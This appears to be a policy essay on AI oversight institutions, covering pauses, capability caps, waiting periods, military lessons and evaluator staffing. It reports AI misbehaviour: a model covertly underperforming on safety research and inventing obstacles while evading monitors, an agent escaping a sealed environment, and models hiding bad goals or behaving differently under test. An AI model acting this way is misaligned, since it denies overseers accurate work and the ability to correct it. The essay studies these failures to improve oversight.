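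He still favoured anticipation when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. He later gave vaccines as an example. If people lacked one kind of knowledge, he put more weight on resilience, and if they lacked both, he relied mainly on it.

By that test, most AI dangers call for resilience, because nobody can forecast their timing well and many of the remedies are unproven. But Wildavsky's argument depends on trial and error, in which people take small risks, notice the harm while it is still small, and adjust. He anticipated the objection about irreversible disasters and answered that people who avoid small trials stay ignorant of larger dangers. This is a good answer for a technology that fails in small ways before it fails in large ones, but a much weaker one if all the small trials go well and the first large failure is a catastrophe.

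### Whether AI will give warnings

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think many defences belong outside the model. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't reveal whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can catch a fraudulent email whichever model wrote it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because everyone would then depend on those developers' safeguards.

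Narayanan has since extended the argument to AI that does AI research. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code but which still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the hard-to-define work between tasks. This would slow the research, which he welcomes because it also gives people places to oversee the process. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast is only partial evidence against his view, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks.

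Other researchers expect a much more sudden change. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarises their view that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up progress and quickly produce superintelligence (systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every mental task).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, adds that the worst failures may stay hidden. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he argues that a capable system with bad goals might realise that its developers would correct it, and behave well until they no longer could. He says that "we don't necessarily have a reliable, fast feedback process" for such errors.

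His argument is about detection, which was already the slowest step in Anthropic's 2026 incidents, even though the models do not seem to have been hiding anything. A system that tried to hide its behaviour would probably be harder to catch. But those incidents were also the kind of early, limited failure that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect before a disaster. Nobody has evidence from systems capable enough to settle whether such warnings will continue.

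The two sides also agree on regulating one danger before it causes a disaster. Narayanan, a leading advocate of resilience, thinks human control could break down if AI builds its own successors in a closed loop without people. He considers that loop a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence.

### What faster correction can do

A simple model shows how much correction time matters. Suppose a flaw in a widely used AI system causes one unit of harm per month at first, and the monthly rate doubles every six months as more people use the system. After *t* months the rate is 2^(t/6). If an institution corrects the flaw after *T* months, the total harm is the area under that curve:

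H(T) = (6 / ln 2) × (2^(T/6) − 1)

An institution that corrects course after two months allows about 2.25 units of harm (8.66 × 0.26). One that takes 12 months, six times as long, allows about 26 units (8.66 × 3), which is more than 11 times the harm. Replacing both sixes in the formula with another doubling time shows the effect of AI speeding up or slowing down.

| Monthly harm doubles every | Total harm if corrected after 2 months | Total harm if corrected after 12 months |
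| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 2.12 | 17.3 |
| 6 months | 2.25 | 26.0 |
| 3 months | 2.54 | 64.9 |

Lengthening the doubling time from six months to 12 would cut total harm by a third for an institution that needs a year to correct course, but by only 6 percent for one that needs two months. The slower institution would gain much more by becoming faster, if it can.

Now suppose that each month in which the flaw remains also carries a 1 percent chance of irrecoverable damage. The chance of getting through *T* months safely is 0.99^T, so the risk is:

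R(T) = 1 − 0.99^T

At a risk of 1 percent per month, a flaw carries a total risk of about 2 percent if it is corrected in two months and 11 percent if it takes 12. But new models bring new flaws. Ten such flaws, corrected in two months each, add up to 20 months of exposure and an 18 percent risk. If each takes 12 months, the risk is 70 percent. Even an institution that corrects flaws in two months needs to prevent some of them, since having five instead of ten would reduce its risk from 18 percent to about 10.

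A constant monthly chance of 1 percent may also be too optimistic. If the chance doubled every six months, as the harm does, the risk from one flaw would be about 1 − 0.99^H(T), which is still only 2 percent over two months but 23 percent over 12 months.

The calculation changes completely if a flaw gives no sign before its first failure and that failure is final. Let *p* be the chance that a new model has such a flaw and that the flaw causes a disaster. After *n* models, the chance of disaster is:

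D(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Correction time does not appear in this formula. If *p* is 10 percent, five models carry a 41 percent risk, whether the institution needs two months to correct an error or 12. Cutting *p* to 2 percent would reduce the risk to about 10 percent. Spreading the same five models over ten years instead of two would leave it at 41 percent unless developers used the extra time to make each model safer. (All these probabilities are invented, and a real *p* would be very hard to estimate.)

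### Plan A

In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors published *AI 2040: Plan A* through the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal. The United States and China would jointly regulate the most advanced AI, so that neither would have to worry about the other cutting corners to get ahead.

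The deal would ban rapid bursts of progress driven by automated AI research. Companies would publish what they do in their largest training data centres, including their training methods, but keep customers' conversations private. Companies in several countries could catch up with the leaders, so that no single project gained overwhelming power. The deal would later include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries could check that it was doing so.

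The plan also covers what happens if the deal fails. Countries would keep building data centres during the deal, so if they later went back to racing, they might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. Kokotajlo wants each side to be able to destroy what the other has built since the deal. Each could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the United States could build its new ones in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a world war.

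Rodriguez and Cox give these dates from the interview and the scenario.

| Date | What happens under Plan A |
| --- | --- |
| 2028 or 2029 | A US president decides to seek a deal with China |
| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 85 percent a year |
| Mid-2030s | Countries pause at AI that outperforms top human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs, and a citizens' dividend supports people |
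| About 2040 | Superintelligence arrives, if researchers have solved the safety problems |

Plan A's pause can continue for as long as the problems remain unsolved, so the plan does not require predicting exactly when superintelligence will be safe. But the pause does have to start in time. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so a president who decides in 2028 or 2029 could easily be too late. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, his colleague Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

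The plan also relies on the prediction that dangerous AI will keep needing large data centres. Kokotajlo says these hold about 99 percent of the relevant computing power and that governments could declare them. He estimates that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that checking would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. He thinks a secret project with smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

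Some critics expect someone to find a training method that needs far less computing power. *introduction for and reactions to plan a* replies that such jumps have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. But a secret project could catch up more easily during the pause, when the open projects stand still. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a hidden 1 percent of the world's computing power could do after just over four years what all of it could do at the start. Publishing training methods would also help the secret project. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress, which would lengthen those four years, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can stop people from thinking of better algorithms.

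Plan A describes how researchers would use the delay. They would first build systems in which independently trained AIs monitor one another, while other teams keep trying to defeat those systems. They would then use better training, and tools for examining how models work internally, to create honest AI researchers at the level of top human experts. Vast numbers of these AI researchers would work on the harder problem of making superintelligence safe. The plan aims to reduce *p*, but people would have to judge whether the AI researchers were honest before trusting their results. If they missed a flaw at that stage, it could undermine everything that followed.

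The authors estimate a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if they do, but he still prefers the plan to every alternative he knows. A stricter treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. It includes draft text and a way to introduce the agreement in stages.

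### OpenAI's capability limits

By October 2026, people in the AI industry were also discussing limits on how intelligent a model may become. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) described the idea as much discussed at The Curve, a conference for AI executives, officials and researchers. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that companies could use for shared safety standards and published OpenAI's own scores.

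Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the larger proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

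Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The model gives a probability to each possible next piece. If it always gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. In general, perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, which is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave each correct piece. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

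Loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, is useful early because companies measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Unlike a limit on computing power, it also reflects improvements in algorithms. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

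To set a limit in the right place, companies would have to predict which abilities appear at which perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted this. OpenAI's perplexity scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though the models came out almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025, which came from later stages of training.

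### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures, welcomed the idea of shared measures and listed three drawbacks. His evidence is in Ifeng's report on the reply (2026).

Perplexity does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

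Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. Even honest companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

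He would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the dangers but are more open to dispute. METR said much of the evidence it saw on acceleration at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, even though it had unusually good access. A company facing a costly delay would probably choose the interpretation that let it continue.

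Perplexity is not easy to verify either. Companies split text into pieces differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare, as Mowshowitz notes. An inspector could reduce the problem by scoring predictions per character and testing every model on the same secret text, but would still have to check whether a company had deliberately made its score worse.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair to the text so far, though OpenAI says it has already accepted one delay. Constantin reports that in September the company suspended training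 and testing of its strongest models after an agent broke out of a sealed training environment. But that pause came after the kind of failure that limits are supposed to prevent.

Under the proposal, companies would wait at a limit until their safeguards were good enough, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But the proposal doesn't require companies to spend the wait on monitoring. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models, and that progress might then jump as soon as the limit moved. Plan A at least tries to deal with a similar build-up of computing power.

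### A waiting period for each new model

Kaplan would combine these measures with an idea from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic's two-week experiment is a shorter version of this wait.

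Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods for new models in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using their previous best model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. Four months is less time than the UK's AI Security Institute needed to build Zero Energy.

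*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows down a little when he should stop. The comparison is reasonable if the aim is to postpone superintelligence until it is safe. But a waiting period also gives evaluators time with each model before the company uses it to build the next, so they might find a hidden flaw while the company can still discard the model. Two weeks is very short for this. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit within Amodei's 90 days.

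A waiting period requires no prediction about which abilities will appear or when, though someone has to decide which models count as frontier models. Verifying compliance means checking how a company uses its own models internally. Anthropic could allow such checks. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

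### Rivals and lost benefits

Any company or country that slows down risks losing its lead to one that does not. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland answers that making the risk very small would take many years and that the American lead over China is much shorter, so the United States probably needs an international deal. Both positions imply that the United States can safely slow down alone only while its lead lasts.

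Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. If he is right, going first would put the United States at less of a disadvantage than it seems. But China could still use the time to catch up, and might then see little reason to sign a deal.

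Enforcement also creates problems. Inspectors could leak industrial or military secrets, and a government with the power to watch every large data centre could abuse that power. Brundage says there are too few qualified auditors to examine hundreds of AI companies properly, so an agreement that starts soon would have to focus on the largest.

Delay would also postpone benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. If he is right, putting off superintelligence until 2040 could mean that many people die of diseases it would have cured. Plan A argues that the economy could still roughly double every year during its slowdown, and that even AI frozen at today's level would change the world as much as the internet did. Growth that fast has no precedent, so the forecast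 is weak evidence that people would lose little by waiting. Governments could end a delay that proved unnecessary, but that would not help anyone who had died in the meantime.

Governments can start preparing before they settle all this. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy in which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open. The strategy includes plans for a crisis and tools for verifying possible agreements. Engineers need time to build and test such tools, so a government that starts only when it wants a deal will have no good way to check whether the other side is keeping it.

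## Which features of military learning carry over to AI

Six features helped armed forces learn between 1919 and 1945. An AI safety institution could try to copy each, though some suit AI better than others.

| Feature | What it did | AI counterpart | Does it carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linked games and exercises | The US Navy tried ideas in games, tested them at sea and used the results to change the next games | Capability tests, crisis exercises and incident records that inform one another | Yes, but different organisations hold each part |
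| Critical reports after success | The German army listed its faults after beating Poland and retrained | Reviews of model releases that seemed to go well | Yes, and AI leaves better records |
| Careers for reformers | American naval aviators could rise to command carriers | Senior posts for people who find failures | Partly, because careers move more slowly than AI |
| Outside intervention | Politicians backed British fighters and American carriers | Ministers, legislators and independent evaluators | Yes, if outsiders can see the evidence |
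| Spare capacity | The US Marines stopped classes to write a manual | Staff who can drop their current work | Yes |
| A clearly defined problem | War with Japan gave the US Navy one subject for 20 years | One named danger | For single dangers, but not for AI as a whole |

People learn most from war games when they act on the results. In *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, Daniels contrasts the US Navy's rigorous analysis of its experiments with the Japanese navy's less rigorous approach. Admiral Yamamoto changed his strategy just before the war partly because he did not trust the findings of Japanese war games. In AI, a public institute may run hacking tests while a think tank runs crisis exercises and a company operates the models. An incident at the company can improve the next exercise only if someone tells the organizers what happened.

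Meir Finkel, who commanded the Israeli military's centre for strategic learning from 2014 to 2019, describes exercises in which the mission can change at the outset and failure is part of the training. Since 2014 the chief of staff has also had his own yearly exercise, which involves no troops and includes surprises. The director of an AI institute could hold a similar exercise, which would take a few days.

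AI evaluators should find it easier to review a success than the German army did, because a model's actions leave a written record, while the army depended on what officers remembered and chose to report. The harder task is getting people to look for faults when nothing seems to have gone wrong. Finkel says Israeli planners start by asking where their own ideas no longer fit reality, and only then study the enemy. In wartime, their army opens a learning centre that aims to send solutions back to units within 24 hours, though he admits that training commanders to use it has had uneven results. Within a day, an AI evaluator could warn every test team that a supposedly sealed network was online, though it could not write a new test that quickly.

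Military career structures are harder to copy. After the US Navy reserved carrier command for aviators, some senior officers went to flight school to qualify, including William Halsey, who later played a major role in the carrier war. An evaluator could require managers to spend a few months reviewing incidents before promotion, which is much quicker than waiting for today's reviewers to become directors. But MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation* points out that officers have only one employer. AI specialists have many, so an institute that blocks its reformers may lose them to a company within months.

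Outsiders often had to protect reformers or overrule a military service. According to Murray, Britain had an effective air defence in 1940 largely because Neville Chamberlain's government had favoured fighters against the advice of the RAF. Admiral Moffett secured the support of leading Republican politicians before he took over the US Navy's aviation bureau, and his connections in Congress kept him there when senior officers tried to remove him. Outsiders need information to intervene well, but according to MIT OpenCourseWare, secrecy meant for enemies also gives a military an excuse to keep civilians out. AI companies have real secrets too, which makes it hard to tell whether a redaction is necessary.

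Spare capacity is the feature a busy institution will most easily give up. Murray writes that in 1931 the Marine Corps Schools in Quantico, Virginia, stopped teaching for five months so their officers could write the first manual for landing troops from the sea. American forces used the manual's doctrine in Europe and the Pacific. The schools could free their officers to write it because teaching could wait. An evaluator whose staff are all testing the next release has nobody free for similar work.

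Focusing on one clear problem helps people compare results from year to year, but may lead them to neglect other problems. The U.S. Naval Institute argues that two decades of planning for Japan delayed the US Navy's work on hunting submarines, although German submarines had been a serious threat in the First World War. The navy had no dedicated organisation for the Atlantic campaign until May 1943. AI has no single opponent, and Daniels thinks its military uses will reach far beyond one service or type of warfare. An AI safety institute can still give each team one problem, such as models leaving their test environments, provided that someone else looks for dangers that no team covers.

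### Posen, Rosen and Finkel

Scholars disagree about what makes armed forces change. Small Wars Journal's *The Innovation Imperative* (2025) lists seven schools of thought. Three of them imply quite different advice for a safety institution.

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* compared France, Britain and Germany between the wars and found that the balance of power between states explained their doctrines better than theories of how organisations behave. In Small Wars Journal's summary of his argument, civilian leaders have to force innovation on the military but lack the expertise to design it, so they work through a "maverick", an officer who agrees that change is necessary. Britain's fighter defences fit this account fairly well. But Hugh Dowding, who built the air defence system, was hardly an outsider. He had run RAF research and development since 1931, and by 1935 he had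 funded the first radar experiments. Both the government's support and years of work inside the service mattered.

Posen would advise a government to find knowledgeable critics inside its AI institute and give them a direct route to a minister. Ministers will probably act only after a scare, so the critics should have a plan ready.

Stephen Rosen (1994), in *Winning the Next War*, argues that armed forces can adapt to a changing world. In his account, change comes from senior officers within a service, who redefine how it will fight and then create a path to promotion for younger officers who work in the new way. Rosen would tell the institute's director to state plainly what the staff's main job has become, for example catching failures of AI systems in use as well as measuring their abilities, and then to promote the people who do it.

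Moffett's career supports both explanations, since he used politicians to win a promotion path for aviators. But Rosen's route is slow. After the 1926 law on carrier command, carriers took most of two decades to become the core of the fleet.

Finkel (2011), in *On Flexibility*, asks how an army can recover from a surprise after the fighting starts. He thinks trying to predict the future battlefield generally doesn't work, and instead proposes four layers of flexibility, which an AI institute could adapt.

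| Layer | In an army | In an AI safety institution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas and doctrine | Junior officers may challenge the official view, and doctrine covers all forms of war | Any evaluator may argue in writing that a test or threshold is wrong |
| Organisation and technology | Units combine different arms, and have more than one way to do vital jobs | Two independent methods look for each serious danger |
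| Command and thinking | Commanders train for surprise, and juniors may act on their own | The person running a test may stop it without asking |
| Fast learning | Lessons and solutions reach the whole force quickly | Every test team hears of a new failure within a day |

The U.S. Naval Institute applied these layers to the U.S. Navy. It found all four in the campaign against German submarines. It also partly credits fast sharing of lessons for the success of American submarines in the Pacific, where captains' patrol reports went to other captains as well as to headquarters. But the institute says that showing that such features correlate with success would take more research.

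Junior people may not be able to do enough on their own. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's army adapts its drones very quickly but often fails to make the improvements standard practice, because that requires senior leaders. Finkel would probably agree, since his first layer depends on senior people who welcome challenges to doctrine.

The three theories differ most when someone finds a fault that managers do not want to fix. If a junior evaluator showed that the institute's main biology test misses an obvious danger, under Finkel's system she could publish the finding internally and start a second test that week. Under Rosen's, the test might change once people like her ran the department. Under Posen's, she would need a minister to overrule her managers.

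Finkel's layers therefore suit frequent errors that people are willing to admit, such as a badly configured test. Anthropic, for example, searched its records in July 2026 without an outside order. Posen's route is better for errors that an institution has reasons to ignore. Commanders in Iraq had asked for better vehicles for years, but the vehicles became a priority only after a Secretary of Defense intervened. Rosen's method is too slow to fix either kind of error by itself, but over several years it affects whether the institute keeps people who can find such errors.

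### Rival companies and states

An army has one chain of command, so a general can order every unit to change its training, but no one can give such an order to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a Chinese laboratory. Even in the armed forces, changes that span two services are especially hard. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, General William DePuy was rewriting US Army doctrine and decided that changing the army was hard enough, so he more or less left everything beyond a certain line on the battlefield to the air force.

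Rivals can share lessons when it suits them. *Adaptation War*, a report from the US policy group SCSP, describes how Russia, China, Iran and North Korea exchange lessons from current wars without a formal alliance. Their common enemies give them a reason to help one another. AI companies would be helping their competitors by sharing lessons, and a company that describes its own failure may also lose customers or face an investigation.

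*The Quick and the Dead* (Clark, Crone and Patt) advises the Pentagon against putting all its learning into one central system, because the slowest mission would hold back the rest. It recommends several feedback loops that each run at their own speed and share only a few services. That arrangement suits AI well, since AI has no central authority. Each company could correct its own tests while sharing a format for incident reports and a contact list with the others. This would not help with decisions that all the companies have to make together, such as a pause.

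### Murray's two periods

Most of the military cases come from 1919 to 1945, but Murray warned in a 2002 lecture that the 1920s and 1930s might be a poor guide to his own time. The First World War had already shown early forms of tank, submarine and carrier warfare. Most forces had a likely opponent, their senior officers had seen combat, and technology changed at a fairly steady pace. The period also lasted only two decades.

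He thought the period from 1872 to 1914 might be a closer parallel. European armies took their lessons from Prussia's quick victory over France in 1870–71. That victory owed more to Bismarck's diplomacy than to the Prussian army, and it revealed little about the next war. Electricity, the telephone, the internal combustion engine and modern chemistry then changed society and weapons. During the long peace, exercises became unrealistic. Germany's annual manoeuvres ended with a cavalry charge led by the Kaiser, until a new chief of staff stopped it.

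Officers noticed the new weapons, and military journals discussed them seriously, but the debates had little effect on most of the officer corps. On 9 September 1914, at Gerdauen in East Prussia, a German brigade that spread out and coordinated its attack with artillery lost 2 percent of its men. One of the brigade's reserve companies attacked in the old way and lost more than half. The better method already existed, but the army had not made sure that every unit used it.

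Political and financial experts agreed that modern societies could not bear a long war, so generals planned for a short one and did not consider what years of fighting would require. An AI institution could guard against the same mistake by listing the assumptions that all its plans share, then running at least one exercise in which the most comfortable one is false.

Methods also failed when armies used them on a larger scale. Before 1914, gunners worked out how to hit targets they could not see, but they did so with only a few guns. The method became much harder to use on battlefields with far more targets. A method for monitoring AI that works on a few hundred conversations could fail in the same way on a few hundred million.

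AI resembles the earlier period in the breadth and speed of change, and in the lack of a past disaster that shows what to prepare for. It differs in how much evidence people get. Murray cites Michael Howard's comparison of a peacetime officer to a surgeon who spends 20 or 30 years practising on dummies before he next operates on a person. Evaluators see real failures every week, though mostly small ones. They are like a surgeon who does minor operations daily and has never done the major one. (Picking the right parallel in advance is hard for anyone. In the same lecture, Murray thought a major conflict unlikely for decades, five months before the United States invaded Iraq. He may have meant a war between great powers.)

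### When models help to oversee models

Unlike a torpedo, an AI model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test, so a good result can be misleading in a way that the US Navy's torpedo trials were not. Evaluators can hide those signs, compare test results with records of real use, and avoid treating a low score as proof that a model lacks an ability.

The same problem affects AI systems that do safety work. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the description called the work safety research, and about 16 percent when the description called it capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful.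 The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI said it would arguably have been right to openly refuse many such tasks, including teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause. The result therefore does not show a general intent to undermine safety research. But an institute that judged the model by its capabilities work would have expected 60 percent more finished items than it got.

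Such a gap is easy to miss in a small trial. With 50 items of each kind, the expected results are five and eight, a difference that chance could easily produce. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between 10 and 16 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, an evaluator needs roughly this many items for each description:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84) / 0.06² ≈ 490

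The formula assumes that the items are independent. If many items come from the same task, the evaluator needs more of them. A company or a large institute can afford this, and should repeat the check for each new model, since Sol's good result did not carry over to Astra.

AI help is still worth having. Models can search far more records than people can, and SCSP recommends using AI to combine lessons from scattered sources. AI is safest for tasks where a person can easily check the answer, such as finding a suspicious record. Designing a whole test is riskier because a subtle omission might go unnoticed. Clark and colleagues add that if an organisation has no quick way to put new ideas into practice, AI only speeds up its thinking and leaves the same bottlenecks in place. An institute that finds a fault in an hour but takes three months to approve a correction should speed up its approvals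 first.

### Hindsight and famous cases

Historians know which forces won, so they tend to look for good habits in the winners. Daniels lists several ways luck helped American carriers succeed: the navy had a leader like Moffett, the losses at Pearl Harbor arguably forced it to rely on carriers instead of battleships, and risky Japanese carrier designs and tactics helped it win at Midway.

Studying only successes makes this worse. In *Predicting Military Innovation*, Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999) found that senior champions and open career paths were signs of a force likely to innovate. They based this on three successful cases and warned that a proper test would need more. If 80 percent of all armed forces, successful or not, had a senior champion of new ideas, there would be a 51 percent chance (0.8³) that three chosen at random all had one. Finding champions in three successful forces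 would therefore be weak evidence that champions help forces innovate.

Finkel's book is better designed because it includes failures. Marcus (2014) reports in *On Flexibility*, a review of the book, that four of its seven cases show flexible forces that recovered from a surprise and three show inflexible forces that did not. If flexibility were unrelated to recovery, a perfect match like this would occur by chance once in 35 times. But that calculation assumes that someone rated each force's flexibility without knowing how it did and chose the cases without regard to the result, and a historian can hardly do either. Israel's flexible habits also did not prevent Hamas's surprise attack of 7 October 2023, although Finkel's theory is mainly about recovering from surprises.

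The French army shared a feature that people admire in the winners, since Murray says it took its staff schools very seriously. But the high command dictated what the schools taught, and in the mid-1930s General Gamelin required officers to get its approval before publishing anything. An AI institute could likewise hold regular exercises and learn little if its director decided the conclusions beforehand.

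Safety institutions can collect better evidence than historians have. They could log every surprise, including those that end harmlessly, and record how well prepared they think they were before they learn the outcome. After 50 entries, they could check whether exercises or spare staff had shortened the time taken to correct course.

### Staffing a 100-person evaluator

Suppose an independent evaluator has 100 technical staff and covers four dangers. The invented numbers below show how it could divide its staff and what should make it change its mind.

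| Work | Staff | Reason to add people | Reason to move people away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting | 8 | Its forecasts lead to earlier preparation | A simple trend line does as well |
| Testing | 52 | Tests become too easy before replacements are ready | Reviews of real use find more serious faults than tests do |
| Incident review | 18 | Suspicious records wait more than a week | Reviewers keep up and catch faults planted to check them |
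| Exercises | 7 | Deciding is the slowest step in correction | Repeated exercises stop exposing new problems |
| Reserve | 15 | Urgent problems have to queue | Surprises are rare |

The evaluator assigns 13 people to testing for each danger, enough to run the current tests while building new ones. The number of incident reviewers depends on how many records arrive. If automated monitors flag 600 records a week and a reviewer can check 40, the evaluator needs 15 reviewers to keep up, plus three to allow for illness and busy weeks. With only 12, the backlog would grow by 120 records a week. After ten weeks, a new record would wait two and a half weeks before anyone read it, and the delay would keep growing.

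The forecasting team is small because short-range forecasts take little work and AI can update them. Its main job is to choose triggers for other teams, such as the score at which they should start building a harder test. The reserve improves old tests and learns other teams' work until something unexpected happens.

The right size for the reserve depends on how often that is. Assume that each surprise takes 60 person-weeks of work, that surprises arrive at random, and that the whole reserve deals with them one at a time. With *r* people, each surprise takes S = 60/r weeks. If *k* surprises arrive in a working year of 46 weeks, the reserve is busy for a share ρ = kS/46 of its time. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from the arrival of a surprise to the end of the work:

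T = S + ρS / (2(1 − ρ))

| Surprises a year | Reserve of 10 | Reserve of 15 | Reserve of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 9.3 weeks | 5.1 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| 8 | Never catches up | 8.6 weeks | 4.6 weeks |
| 10 | Never catches up | 17.3 weeks | 5.8 weeks |

If there are four surprises a year, adding five people to a reserve of 15 would save less than two weeks per surprise, and they might do more good building tests. If there are ten, adding them would cut the average time per surprise from 17 weeks to six, because a reserve of 15 would be busy 87 percent of the time and most new problems would have to wait for old ones.

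If the evaluator logs ten surprises in its first year and its forecasters do no better than a trend line, it should move five of its eight forecasters to the reserve and keep three to set triggers. If AI halved the work of responding to each surprise, a reserve of 10 people would do as well as the reserve of 20 in the table, but the evaluator should first confirm that the AI works as hard on safety tasks as on others.

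If there is evidence that a first failure could be irrecoverable, the evaluator should move people into testing before release rather than enlarge its reserve, because a larger reserve cannot help with damage that nobody can undo. This holds even if the evaluator's log shows that it was handling ordinary surprises too slowly.
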